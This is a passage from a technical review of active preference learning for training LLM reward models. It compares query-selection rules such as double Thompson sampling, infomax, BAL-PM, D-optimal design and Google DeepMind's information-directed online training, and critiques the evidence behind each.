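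The results also give little evidence that seeking uncertainty itself helps. Sparring alone did about as well as MaxVar at the smaller budget and better at the larger one. Both rules picked from a larger set of responses and always included one that the reward model scored highly, so their gain over random pairs may come from comparing better responses.

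## Four ways of choosing responses from a fixed language model

Cercola and colleagues' results leave it unclear whether choosing pairs helped because the system sought out uncertainty or because it compared better responses. An earlier, larger experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues, published in 2024, partly separates these explanations. It was the first direct comparison on a language model of passive sampling (two random responses), Boltzmann exploration (two responses that a point estimate scores highly), infomax and double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling performed best by a wide margin. Later experiments have changed both the ranking and the likely reasons for it, but most start from this design.

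### The experiment

Each round starts with 32 prompts from Anthropic's Helpfulness Base set, a public collection of conversations with an assistant. Gemini Nano generates the candidate responses, 100 per prompt for every rule except passive sampling. The rule picks two responses to each prompt, and the simulated labeller built on Gemini Pro chooses between them.

Gemini Nano stays fixed. The reward model is a small head trained on the features from Gemini Nano's last layer, or ten heads for infomax and double Thompson sampling. Training uses the most recent 3,200 answers, so after 100 rounds each new batch replaces the oldest one.

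For each of 2,048 unseen test prompts, the system writes 100 responses and returns the one its reward model scores highest. The labeller then compares this response with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Each learning curve is an average over five random seeds.

The labeller repeats its own answer only about 62% of the time, which is the rate we would expect if the better response in a typical pair won about 75% of comparisons. The system trains only on these noisy choices. For the test, the team removed some of the noise by averaging the labeller's preference probabilities.

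The simulator also made extensive tuning practical. The team searched over three learning rates, five regularisation strengths, three amounts of training per round and, for the ensembles, three settings for how much the heads differ at the start. A full search would cover 135 combinations for each ensemble method. At 40,000 queries per run, that would take 5.4 million labels, more than anyone could afford to buy from human raters.

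### Labels saved

Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 queries to reach the win rate that passive sampling reached with 30,000. At $1 a label, the bottom of Lambert's price range, that would save about $27,000. But it takes more computing, because generating 100 responses for each of 3,000 prompts makes 300,000 responses, compared with 60,000 for 30,000 passive queries.

The tenfold figure depends on where on the curves it is measured. All four curves level off, and near a plateau a small difference in win rate means a large difference in labels. If passive sampling had gained only one percentage point between 15,000 and 30,000 queries, a rule that was one point better at 15,000 would appear to halve the labels needed. The limit on stored answers may also hurt passive sampling. Double Thompson sampling reached the target at about the time its store filled up, but by the time the passive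 system reached it, that system had discarded almost 27,000 of its 30,000 answers. Those answers had already shaped the weights, but a passive system that kept training on all of them might have needed fewer labels.

Dwaracherla and colleagues expect the saving to grow with scale, possibly to several orders of magnitude once interactions number in the billions. They base this on a plot of the queries needed by double Thompson sampling against those needed by each alternative, in which the curves look concave. They admit that the plot isn't conclusive. Their text also puts double Thompson sampling on the horizontal axis, where a concave curve from the origin would mean that the saving shrinks, so their argument works only if the axes are the other way round.

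### The best rule without uncertainty

Boltzmann exploration did best among the rules that use a point estimate. The team tried temperatures from 0 to 1,000, and low ones worked best. At those temperatures, the rule nearly always compares the two highest-scoring responses. At very high temperatures it performed like passive sampling, as expected. A variant that always included the top response and sampled the other from the Boltzmann distribution did no better.

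None of these variants deliberately pairs a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one, and Melikidze and colleagues later got some of their best results from such pairs. The team's conclusion that Boltzmann exploration is about the best one can do with a point estimate is therefore too strong.

Boltzmann exploration at a low temperature and double Thompson sampling both compare strong responses, so the difference between them is better evidence for the value of uncertainty estimates than either method's lead over passive sampling. However, Boltzmann exploration uses one head and double Thompson sampling uses ten, and averaging ten heads could improve the final choice among 100 responses even if the queries were no better. The ensemble predicted individual preferences about as well as the point estimate, which suggests that this effect is small. Infomax also had ten heads and still ended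 far behind double Thompson sampling.

### Why infomax fell behind

Infomax performed very well in the early rounds but later fell far short of double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it used labels on responses already known to be poor. Every prompt brings 100 new responses, so "already known" must mean that the reward model can predict their quality from labels on similar responses to other prompts.

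This fits the timing. At the start the reward model has learned almost nothing, so nearly any answer improves it. Later, the test depends on small differences among the best few responses. Only 45 of the 4,950 possible pairs consist of two top-ten responses, so infomax would select such a pair in about 0.9% of queries if the most uncertain pair were equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking. Double Thompson sampling instead concentrates its queries on likely winners.

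The reward model's limited capacity may have made this worse. A small head on frozen features can't fit every preference, so it will tend to be most accurate on the kinds of pairs it trains on. Double Thompson sampling trains it on pairs of strong responses, which resemble the choices in the test, while infomax uses pairs on which its heads disagree. Once the store is full, answers about other kinds of pairs also drop out of the training data.

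The team didn't test the two explanations separately. If the problem is wasted labels, infomax should fall behind with any reward model, whereas if the problem is capacity, it should do better when the reward model can learn new features. In 2026, Asghari and colleagues, from the same group, chose a version of infomax for a system that trains both the policy and the reward model's main network, but they didn't compare it with double Thompson sampling.

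The test also favors double Thompson sampling, because it scores a reward model only on finding the best response. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this isn't enough. A reward model can identify the best of three responses without ranking the other two correctly, which matters when its scores are used to train a policy. Infomax might have done better relative to double Thompson sampling on a test of the whole ranking.

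### Recovering from a wrong belief

To show how uncertainty helps, Dwaracherla and colleagues track two responses to one test prompt. Double Thompson sampling ends up choosing the first response, while Boltzmann exploration ends up choosing the second. The labeller prefers the first response 57.5% of the time.

At some points during training, the double Thompson sampling system also predicts that the second response is better. But the upper end of its uncertainty range, two standard deviations above the prediction, stays above 50%, so it never rules out the first. After 40,000 queries it correctly predicts that the first is better, while the Boltzmann system doesn't recover from the same mistake.

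The team attributes the recovery to the system resolving its uncertainty. The prompt comes from the test set, so neither system could have received feedback on this pair, and the relevant feedback must have concerned other prompts. If the heads disagree about a feature of these two responses, such as how much detail is helpful, they will probably disagree about it on other prompts too, and double Thompson sampling can gather feedback on it whenever it affects which response looks best. A low-temperature Boltzmann rule would keep comparing the kinds of responses that already score highly.

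This is a plausible account of one example, but the example is weak evidence. A preference of 57.5% is close to a tie, so choosing the wrong response does little harm. Distinguishing it from 50% by two standard errors would take about 180 direct comparisons. With a difference this small, two systems could also fall on opposite sides of 50% by chance.

### Predicting several answers at once

Double Thompson sampling depends on the ensemble's heads disagreeing where the reward model has something to learn. Accuracy on single comparisons doesn't measure this, so Dwaracherla and colleagues trained a point estimate and an ensemble on 40,000 queries each and compared two kinds of loss. The two models had similar marginal loss, which is the usual −ln P for one answer at a time. The ensemble had much lower joint loss, which is −ln P for a whole set of answers.

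To see how the two losses can differ, suppose two labellers answer the same query. A point estimate gives response A a 50% chance of being preferred. In an ensemble, half the heads give A 95% and the other half give it 5%, so the average is also 50%. The probability that the two answers match is 50% under the point estimate and 90.5% under the ensemble. The table shows the average loss in two situations.

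| Model | One answer | Two answers, if labellers pick A 95% of the time | Two answers, if the responses are truly tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Divided ensemble | 0.69 | 1.01 | 1.92 |

The ensemble's joint loss is lower if its disagreement reflects something it could learn, and higher if the responses really are tied. The measure therefore penalises a model for mistaking label noise for missing knowledge, which would lead it to waste queries on ties.

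Repeating one query isn't a sufficient test, though. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) describes a bag of coins, each with its own unknown chance of landing heads. A model that wrongly assumes all the coins share one unknown chance will make ideal predictions about repeated tosses of any single coin, but it is useless for choosing between coins because each toss changes its predictions for all of them equally.

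Drawing many coins at random has the opposite weakness. In a large bag, the same coin rarely comes up twice, so a model that never learns from earlier tosses scores almost as well as an ideal one. The problem quickly becomes severe with more complex inputs. In a simple logistic regression with five or more input dimensions, even 10,000 random inputs didn't produce a twofold gap in loss between an ideal model and one that always predicts 50%.

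Their solution, dyadic sampling, draws two inputs at random and then draws repeatedly from those two to fill a larger batch, for example of ten. Repeating the inputs tests whether the model would learn from an answer, and using two tests whether it would wrongly apply an answer about one to the other. Ten draws were enough to distinguish the models in the logistic regression. For the reward models, the two inputs are queries, and the loss compares the predicted answers with the labeller's true preference probabilities.

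*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves that a model with a small marginal loss can still make decisions no better than random guessing, whereas a small joint loss guarantees nearly optimal decisions. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for bandit problems, in which a system learns by repeatedly choosing among options. Dyadic loss only approximates the full joint loss, and Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do well on dyadic loss and badly on the full joint loss.

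Dwaracherla and colleagues reasonably call their result a sanity check. A point estimate is an easy baseline to beat because it has to treat answers as independent. The point estimate would be unbeatable only if it had learned the exact preference probabilities, and the ensemble's advantage shows that it was still some way off after 40,000 queries. The comparison doesn't show that ten small heads estimate uncertainty well compared with other methods.

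### Shared features and a single judge

Using more than ten heads did little to improve the performance of double Thompson sampling. Ten may be enough, or further heads on the same frozen features may add little.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much the shared network matters. They pretrained five copies of a language model, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when one of them picked the best of many responses, models from the same copy rated the pick higher than models from other copies did. Given 16 responses, two models from different copies disagreed about which was best more than half the time. This suggests that reward models fine-tuned from the same copy tend to overrate the same responses, so a method that asks for feedback where they disagree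 would miss those responses.

Some errors of this kind would lower the win rates in the Gemini experiment, because the labeller uses a different, larger network. The labeller's own errors are harder to detect, because it also judges the results. If it overrates long or formulaic responses, a reward model trained with a better selection rule will learn this preference sooner, which will raise the win rate.

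Eisenstein and colleagues reduced this risk by adding a second judge, a large language model that hadn't seen the data used to train their reward models. They showed it each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first position. They still found faults that ensembles didn't remove. Models tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answers, and those tuned for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long.

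The training prompts, the test prompts and the labeller's own training data all come from Anthropic's collections of assistant conversations, so the experiment can't show whether the ranking holds for subjects such as programming or mathematics. Asghari and colleagues later used about 200,000 prompts covering these and other subjects.

### When the policy cannot improve

When a reward model picks the best of 100 responses from Gemini Nano, the result can only be as good as the best candidate. The team chose this test because it avoids the delicate tuning of reinforcement learning. It also approximates a trained policy, but Eisenstein and colleagues cite a bound under which choosing the best of 100 moves the output distribution at most 3.6 nats from the original model in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The experiment therefore doesn't test the reward model on the more unusual responses that a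 trained policy might produce.

Dwaracherla and colleagues say their curves level off because of the reward model's limited capacity. But widening the point estimate's hidden layers from 128 to as many as 2,048 units didn't substantially improve its predictions. The frozen features or the fixed supply of responses seem more likely to be the limit than the size of the head.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, found evidence that the supply of responses matters. They recreated the design on a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter language model and compared it with systems that also trained the language model. The version with a fixed language model stopped improving once its reward model had converged, which they attribute to the fixed language model's limits.

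They also argue that double Thompson sampling, the best rule in the Gemini experiment, didn't suit the experiment's goal. The rule is designed to keep regret low during data collection, but the experiment measured only the quality of the final responses.

To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a language model with three selection rules. The first was double Thompson sampling. The second picked the pair of responses with the most uncertain reward gap. The third was a hybrid that picked one response by Thompson sampling and then the opponent whose chance of beating it was most uncertain. Double Thompson sampling produced the best responses during data collection, and the pure uncertainty rule produced the worst. But the hybrid produced the best trained model, followed by pure uncertainty and then double Thompson sampling.

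Part of the reason may be how the language model learns. These systems trained it directly on the preference pairs, and Liu and colleagues point out that two similarly good responses give such training a weaker signal. The Gemini experiment avoided this problem because it used the answers only to train a reward model. The labeller was also different. In the comparison of the three rules, it always preferred the response with the higher score, so near-ties were worth asking about, as they were with the error-free teacher in *B-Pref*.

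Changing the learner and the labeller was thus enough to reverse the ranking of double Thompson sampling and a rule that selects only for uncertainty. Other changes to the setup have had similar effects. Melikidze and colleagues found that, with responses from 30 language models, double Thompson sampling produced worse reward models than random choice, while their version of infomax did about as well as random choice. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* found that double Thompson sampling again lagged behind when the options were a small fixed set, and was sometimes worse than uniform sampling.

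## Choosing from a fixed pool of response pairs

Many labelling projects start with a stored pool of response pairs and decide only which ones to label, rather than generating new responses for each query. A fixed pool also lets researchers test selection rules on real human judgements. They take a labelled dataset, hide the labels and reveal only those for the pairs the rule selects.

### Why uncertain pairs come in clusters

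Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, chose from a pool of about 92,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries. The pool covers about 14,000 posts, so each post appears in six or seven pairs on average. The reward model is an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen seven-billion-parameter language model. In each of 75 rounds, the rule picks 320 pairs, and the system then retrains the ensemble from scratch on all the labels so far.

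Choosing pairs by information gain, computed with Houlsby and colleagues' method BALD, did no better than random choice when tested on held-out Reddit pairs. Gleave and Irving had reported the same result in 2022. Melo and colleagues blame poor uncertainty estimates and the selection of pairs in batches. BALD scores each pair as if it were the only query before the next update. Pairs that share a post have similar features, so if the ensemble's uncertainty is high for one, it is probably high for the others, and several of them rank in the top 320 together. Labeling one would make the rest less informative, but their scores don't change until the whole batch has been labeled.

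In the earlier example, where two reward models gave a pair probabilities of 90% and 10%, the answer provided 0.53 bits of information. Asking the same question again would add only 0.21 bits, and ten copies could never provide more than 1 bit, because there are only two models to tell apart. BALD would count 0.53 bits for each copy, or 5.3 bits in total. Different summaries of one post overlap less than exact copies, but BALD overcounts their information in the same way. Only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct, and some appeared more than ten times.

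The exact remedy is to compute the information in the whole batch, but 320 two-way answers have about 10⁹⁶ possible combinations. Melo and colleagues consider even the usual approximations too slow at this scale. Their own rule, BAL-PM, keeps BALD's score and adds a term that spreads the prompts out:

score = information gain + β × (ln D − ψ(n + 1)).

The extra term estimates how much a prompt would add to the entropy, or spread, of the selected prompts. D is twice the distance from the prompt to its 13th nearest neighbour, measured in the language model's features, so prompts in sparse regions score higher. The count n is the number of already selected prompts closer than that neighbour. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, so the first selected neighbour lowers the bracket by 1, the second by 1/2 and the third by 1/3. After each pick, the system updates the counts, which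 takes very little computing, but doesn't recompute the information gains until the next round. The extra term has the most influence early on and fades as the pool runs out of unfamiliar prompts.

The score was the probability that the reward model gave to held-out human answers. BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random choice to reach the same score on Reddit, and 68% fewer to do so on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. All the training labels came from Reddit, so the 68% reflects how well the reward model carries over to news. It is weak evidence of how many labels BAL-PM would save when choosing from a pool of news summaries. The reduction on Reddit was almost the same with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters (32% and 31%).

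These percentages come from fairly flat curves. On Reddit, the average log-likelihood lies between roughly −0.63 and −0.61, not far above the −0.69 that a model would get by always predicting 50%. Melo and colleagues didn't train a policy, so it is unclear how such a difference would affect a chatbot's answers.

In the ablations, removing either the diversity term or the information gain made BAL-PM perform worse, so variety alone doesn't explain the result. Replacing information gain with total uncertainty about the answer made it perform much worse. Human labellers typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons like these, so the weakness of maximum entropy sampling also shows up with real people's answers. However, if nonsensical prompts are scattered across the feature space, BAL-PM's diversity term will favour them.

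### The most informative gap is not zero

BAL-PM needs an ensemble to tell missing knowledge from noise. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use a measure from classical statistics that needs only one reward model. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of the features in the network's last layer. For a single feature, the Fisher information in a comparison, which measures how precisely its answer pins down the weight, is

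p(1 − p) × (feature difference)²,

where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins. The first factor is largest when the outcome is open. The second is largest when the responses differ a lot, because a comparison can't reveal the value of a feature that both responses share equally. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided query to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which says little about how good either of them is.

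When little uncertainty remains, the information gain in bits equals the Fisher information multiplied by the weight's current variance and divided by 1.39.

As the reward gap between two responses grows, one factor increases and the other decreases. If only one feature matters and its weight is 1, the feature difference equals the reward gap u, measured in logits, the unit of reward gaps in the Bradley–Terry formula. The information is then u² p(1 − p).

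| Predicted gap (logits) | Chance that the favourite wins | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives u × tanh(u/2) = 2, which puts the maximum at about 2.4 logits. The most informative pair is therefore one in which the favoured response has a 92% chance of being preferred. A pair with even odds gives no information about the weight here, because two responses with the same feature value would tie whatever the weight was.

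A similar result holds for dose-response experiments, where a second unknown shifts the whole curve. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) puts the best measurements for that case at 1.54 logits on either side of the midpoint, where the outcome has an 18% or 82% chance. Preferences normally have no such shift, since swapping the two responses must reverse the gap, but a labeller who favours whichever response comes first would introduce one. With or without the shift, the best feature difference depends on the weight that the experiment is meant to find. If the weight is half as large, the difference has to be twice as large.

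Asking about near-ties is right when the feature differences are all about the same size, because then only p(1 − p) varies. With several features, a pair can also be tied because large differences cancel out. Suppose detail and clarity each have a weight of 1, and one response is ahead by 3 on detail and behind by 3 on clarity. The predicted gap is zero, but the total information is 4.5, all of it about how the two weights compare. If the response were ahead by 3 on detail and equal on clarity, the total would be 0.41.

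The advice to "ask about clear gaps" is right when near-ties are mostly pairs of similar responses and the gaps in the pool are modest. Labeller agreement of 60% to 75% is what the Bradley–Terry formula would produce if every pair had a gap of 1.0 to 1.8 logits. The most informative gap along a single feature is 2.4 logits, so pairs with a somewhat clearer winner than usual would be more informative. The advice also suits the very start, when the system can't predict any winner. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) plan their queries before collecting any answers, so they give every option the same chance of being chosen. This makes p(1 − p) constant, so the design favours large feature differences. It needed fewer queries than random selection to learn a user's taste in generated images.

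Careless answers weaken the case for large gaps. If labellers choose at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the best gap falls to about 2 logits, and a pair with a gap of 5 loses nine-tenths of its value, because an upset could now just be a slip. (Selecting pairs by predicted quality gap, so that a policy has clear contrasts to learn from, rests on a different argument.)

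### From one pair to a whole batch

With many features, the Fisher information of a comparison is a matrix, and the matrices of different comparisons add up. A design criterion turns the total into a single number. D-optimal design maximises the determinant, which shrinks the volume of the region where the true weights could lie. G-optimal design minimises the variance of the least certain prediction.

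Maximizing the determinant discourages repetition without a separate diversity term. Suppose we have 1 unit of information about each of two features, and two more queries will each add 1 unit. The determinant becomes 3 × 1 = 3 if both queries go to the first feature, and 2 × 2 = 4 if they go to different features.

Shen and colleagues compared D-optimal selection with random choice, near-ties, the largest predicted gaps, a batch version of BALD and two rules based on feature diversity. They also tested a version of D-optimal selection that counts the information from earlier rounds. They used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, responses from three language models of two to eight billion parameters, and a public reward model as the labeller. In each round, the rule chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from about 20,000.

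Both D-optimal versions ranked responses better, picked better ones out of 500, and varied less between runs. But neither the trained reward model nor the labeller was exposed to real human disagreement, so the comparison with BALD doesn't apply directly to the Reddit pool.

Smaller batches also helped the D-optimal rules, possibly because the rules choose each batch by an approximation. Searching for the best set of pairs is intractable, so Shen and colleagues score every pair by how much the determinant would change if the pair's weight in the full pool changed slightly, and take the highest-scoring pairs. A pair with many near-copies in the pool gets a lower score, but the copies all get nearly the same score, so several can still enter the same batch.

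Every rule performed better with pairs of responses to different prompts, and the near-tie rule improved the most. This fits the trade-off example, because two answers to the same prompt may tie because they are alike, while tied answers to different prompts usually differ in many features.

### Rare prompts

The G-optimal approach protects against a different failure, in which the labels miss an unusual kind of prompt. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* constructs an example with N prompts. The two responses differ in the same feature on every prompt, but on one prompt they also differ in a second feature, which decides the winner. A system that labels far fewer than N random prompts will probably miss that prompt and get it wrong, by a reward of ln(N − 1). The paper's algorithm, APO, also chooses the prompts, so its worst error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after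 T labels. In general, no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor and a constant, though the constant can be very large.

The example depends on judging a system by its worst prompt. With 1,000 prompts, the error on the one rare prompt is 6.9, but the average error over all of them is 0.007. Whether the error on the rare prompt matters depends on whether that prompt is trivial or concerns something serious, such as a medical emergency.

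In practice, the advantage over random choice was large. On film reviews labeled by a sentiment classifier, *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* reports that a reward model trained on 5% of 5,000 pairs was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, policies trained with APO's reward model won 60% of comparisons against policies trained with a reward model from randomly chosen pairs. However, the dialogue pool had been altered to show why selection matters. Pairs with a reward gap below 1 made up 56% of the training pool, up from 43% of the original data, so random choice picked more near-ties than it would have from the original data.

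### Only the sign matters

Wide uncertainty isn't always worth removing. Zhao and Jun consider a system that has to predict the winner of every pair in the pool, but not the exact gaps. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3, give or take 2, and another has 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first interval is four times as wide, but it runs from 1 to 5, so the winner is already clear. The second runs from −0.3 to 0.7, which includes zero, so either response could be the winner. A G-optimal rule would choose the first pair to label, while Zhao and Jun's would choose the second.

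Their design divides the labelling budget among the pairs so as to minimise the largest value of

standard error of the estimated gap / size of the true gap.

G-optimal design uses only the numerator, and D-optimal design uses the overall volume of uncertainty. Neither accounts for where an interval lies. The true gaps are unknown at the start, so the algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it estimates the gaps, sets aside pairs whose winner is clear, and aims for greater precision on the rest. At the end, it must collect a new label for every query it has made to keep its statistical guarantee. This doubles the number of labels for those queries.

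A simpler greedy version skips this and always asks about the pair with the largest

half-width of the interval − |estimated gap|.

This is −1 for the first pair above and 0.3 for the second. Zhao and Jun prove how many labels the subtraction can save when each pair has its own feature. If d − 1 pairs have a gap of 1 and the last has a small gap ε, a G-optimal rule needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it keeps measuring all the pairs about equally. The greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels for the G-optimal rule and 200 for the greedy rule, ignoring constants and logarithms.

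Those savings come from identifying the better of two nearly equal responses, which hardly matters. A response whose reward is 0.1 higher wins 52.5% of the time, and choosing the other one would barely affect a user. The objective still counts this mistake as heavily as confusing a good answer with a terrible one.

The greedy rule still did well on real preferences. Zhao and Jun used human labels from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a linear reward model on frozen features from a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule gave more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than random choice, choosing near-ties, APO, D-optimal selection, and a rule that takes the first sufficiently uncertain pair. D-optimal selection did well early and then levelled off, while choosing near-ties started slowly and nearly caught up.

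The near-tie rule failed badly in a synthetic test with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. The hard pairs all shared one direction in feature space, so the rule kept measuring that direction and left many easy pairs uncertain. Subtracting the gap from the width avoids this, because a pair with a moderate gap can still rank first if the estimate of that gap is very uncertain.

Zhao and Jun also tested whether the reward models could pick good responses. For each of 1,000 new prompts, a Qwen2.5 model wrote eight responses, the trained reward model chose one, and two larger reward models scored the choice. Unlike the judge in the Gemini experiment, these two hadn't supplied the training labels. The greedy rule outscored all five alternatives with both judges and at all three label budgets. Its lead over D-optimal selection was among the smaller leads, and some of the confidence intervals included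 zero.

### What the labels are for, and who gives them

Ranking accuracy is still only a proxy for policy quality. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a criterion for choosing pairs when the policy is trained with DPO. They prove that the choice of pairs affects the policy's expected shortfall through a single information matrix, which gives more weight to errors that would change what the policy does. The method first generates a large pool of responses, then selects all the pairs before any labels arrive, which suits projects that send all their work to annotators in one batch. It used labels more efficiently than common selection rules on film reviews and on Anthropic's dialogues.

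If an LLM judge supplies some of the labels, choosing pairs can also increase the effect of its biases on the reward model. For example, a judge might overrate long answers to mathematics questions and underrate them in casual chat. The two errors may cancel over a random sample, but a rule that scores mathematics pairs as more informative will select more of them, and the reward model will learn to favour longer answers. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show that calibrating the judge beforehand doesn't prevent this, because the calibration holds only for the original mix of pairs.

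Their design estimates human preferences and the judge's bias together, using some trusted human labels. It subtracts the part of each pair's Fisher information that the bias could explain equally well, and gives more weight to whatever affects the policy. In tests with 17 judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the subtraction lowered estimated policy regret by 29.1% compared with the same design without it. The gains tended to be larger for judges whose bias was harder to distinguish from human preferences.

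## Information-directed exploration while the language model is trained

With a stored pool of responses or a fixed language model, better labels can't improve the answers. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed this limit in March 2026 by updating both the reward model and the policy after every batch of labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched offline training with 200,000. They project that a million labels would match a billion used offline. The tenfold reduction was measured in a simulation, the thousandfold one is an extrapolation, and query selection accounts for only part of each.

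### The experiment

The policy starts as a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The labeller is the simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and there are 200,000 training prompts. Each round of the information-directed method works as follows:

1. Take 64 prompts and sample sixteen responses to each from the current policy.
2. For each prompt, send the labeller the pair whose predicted preference varies most across 100 ensemble members.
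3. Update the reward model on the 64 answers.
4. Update the policy on the labelled pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, using each pair in both orders.
5. Take 64 more prompts, sample sixteen responses to each, and update the policy on the two highest- and two lowest-scoring responses, without asking for any labels.

Asghari and colleagues compared this with three other ways of training:

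| Method | Source of the responses | Policy training | Pair sent to the labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Once, after all the labels are in | Two random samples |
| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 400 batches | From scratch, every 400 batches | Two random samples |
| Online | The current policy | After every batch | Two of sixteen, at random |
| Information-directed | The current policy | After every batch | The most uncertain pair of sixteen |

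Periodic training improves as the period gets shorter, but each period requires a new reward model and a new policy. With 400 batches per period, 200,000 labels require about eight rounds of retraining. Online training avoids this retraining by adjusting the existing models. Updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model, worked somewhat better than offline training but much worse than online training.

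The information-directed method generates 32 responses per label, compared with about four for offline training (two for the labeller and two for training the policy). The two methods perform equally well when the information-directed method uses 20,000 labels and offline training uses 200,000, which require 640,000 and about 800,000 responses respectively. At that point, the saving in labels therefore doesn't require extra text generation.

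### Fixed and trained heads

The uncertainty estimate comes from 100 pairs of small networks on top of the reward model's main network. One network in each pair, called the prior network, has random weights that never change, while the other learns from the labels. The reward model adds their outputs, so each pair gives a different plausible reward function.

Suppose the labels imply a score of 1 for a certain kind of response. If one prior network gives it 3 and another gives it −2, their trained partners will learn to output −2 and 3, so both totals will be 1. For a response unlike anything in the data, training has not taught the partners to cancel out the prior networks, so the totals will still differ. The prior networks thus maintain disagreement where labels are missing, even though every pair trains on the same labels.

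A separate head supplies both the point estimate and the rewards that train the policy, and only its training changes the main network. The ensemble can therefore improve the policy only by selecting better queries, which makes the comparison with online training cleaner than if the ensemble also scored the final responses. The point-estimate head has two hidden layers here and is linear in the other methods, but the larger head didn't help those methods when the team tried it.

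The example pairs that Asghari and colleagues present are less informative about uncertainty than they seem, because the team chose them with the initial reward model, before it had learned from any label. The heads of that model are random functions of the main network's features, so their disagreement mostly reflects how different the two responses are. For a question about why the US government restricted gold hoarding in 1933, the lowest-variance pair consists of two nearly identical sentences, while the responses in the highest-variance pair reach the same conclusion through different reasoning. A rule that picked the two least similar responses might do about as well early on, but the experiment doesn't include one.

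### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then collapsed, which the team calls "tanking". Their solution is to add a small positive constant to the training signal. Keeping an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate limits the damage but gives a worse policy.

The policy learns through a variant of REINFORCE, an algorithm that changes the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to a signal. For a response that the reward model expects to beat its partner with probability p, the signal is

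p − ½ + ε,

where ε is the affirmative nudge. If p is 0.7 and there is no nudge, the better response gets +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. With an illustrative ε of 0.02, they get +0.22 and −0.18. Two responses that the reward model considers equally good each get +0.02 instead of zero.

The nudge may prevent a collapse by counteracting a drift of probability towards text that the policy never sampled and the reward model never scored. Lowering the probability of a bad response can cause this drift. The nudge tends to move probability the other way, because the system samples each token from only the five most likely, and making the sampled responses more likely takes probability from the thousands of other tokens. If the system sampled from exactly the distribution it was updating, a constant nudge would have no effect on average. It would make every response more likely in proportion to how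 often it appears, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because they must add up to 1.

A second safeguard penalises the policy for moving away from a running average of its own recent weights. That average moves with the policy, so the penalty slows change but doesn't tie the policy to the original model.

### Exploration's share of the saving

The tenfold saving is relative to offline training, which differs from information-directed training in more than how it chooses queries. Information-directed training also collects responses from an improving policy, trains that policy on the best and worst of sixteen responses, and uses the nudge. Online training does all of this too, so the gap between the online and information-directed curves is the best measure of what exploration adds.

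In the published curves, the information-directed method has the higher win rate. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, describes online and periodic training as helpful but not enough to close the gap. Asghari and colleagues don't quantify how much of the reduction in labels comes from exploration. If online training needed 50,000 labels to reach the same win rate, the other changes would account for a fourfold reduction and exploration for a further 2.5-fold reduction. Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier exploration methods reduced the labels needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts.

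Their rule is a version of infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling when Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the language model fixed. Infomax may suit a changing policy better. As the policy improves, it writes fewer poor responses, so fewer labels go to them.

The method's name can also mislead. In bandit theory, information-directed sampling usually means choosing the action with the lowest value of

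(expected shortfall in reward)² / information gain.

A 2025 paper by Qi and colleagues applies information-directed sampling to RLHF. In the earlier example with four responses, the ratio is about 1.4 for the two good responses and 58 for the two poor ones, so this rule would compare the good pair. Asghari and colleagues' rule has no term for the shortfall and would compare the poor pair.

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, give figures for exploration in systems that all update the policy online. Their baseline, online DPO, sends the labeller two random responses from the current policy. COPO adds a bonus for rarely seen responses to the training loss. SEA is the method of Liu and colleagues, who had tested it on language models of one to 6.9 billion parameters, and it chooses pairs with an ensemble. AERO also decides which prompts need a label:

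1. Sample twenty responses to each prompt, and let every ensemble member vote for the one it scores highest.
2. Split the batch of prompts into a high-disagreement and a low-disagreement group, at the point that best separates their vote entropies.
3. For high-disagreement prompts, pick one response by Thompson sampling, pair it with the response whose reward gap from it is most uncertain, and ask the labeller.
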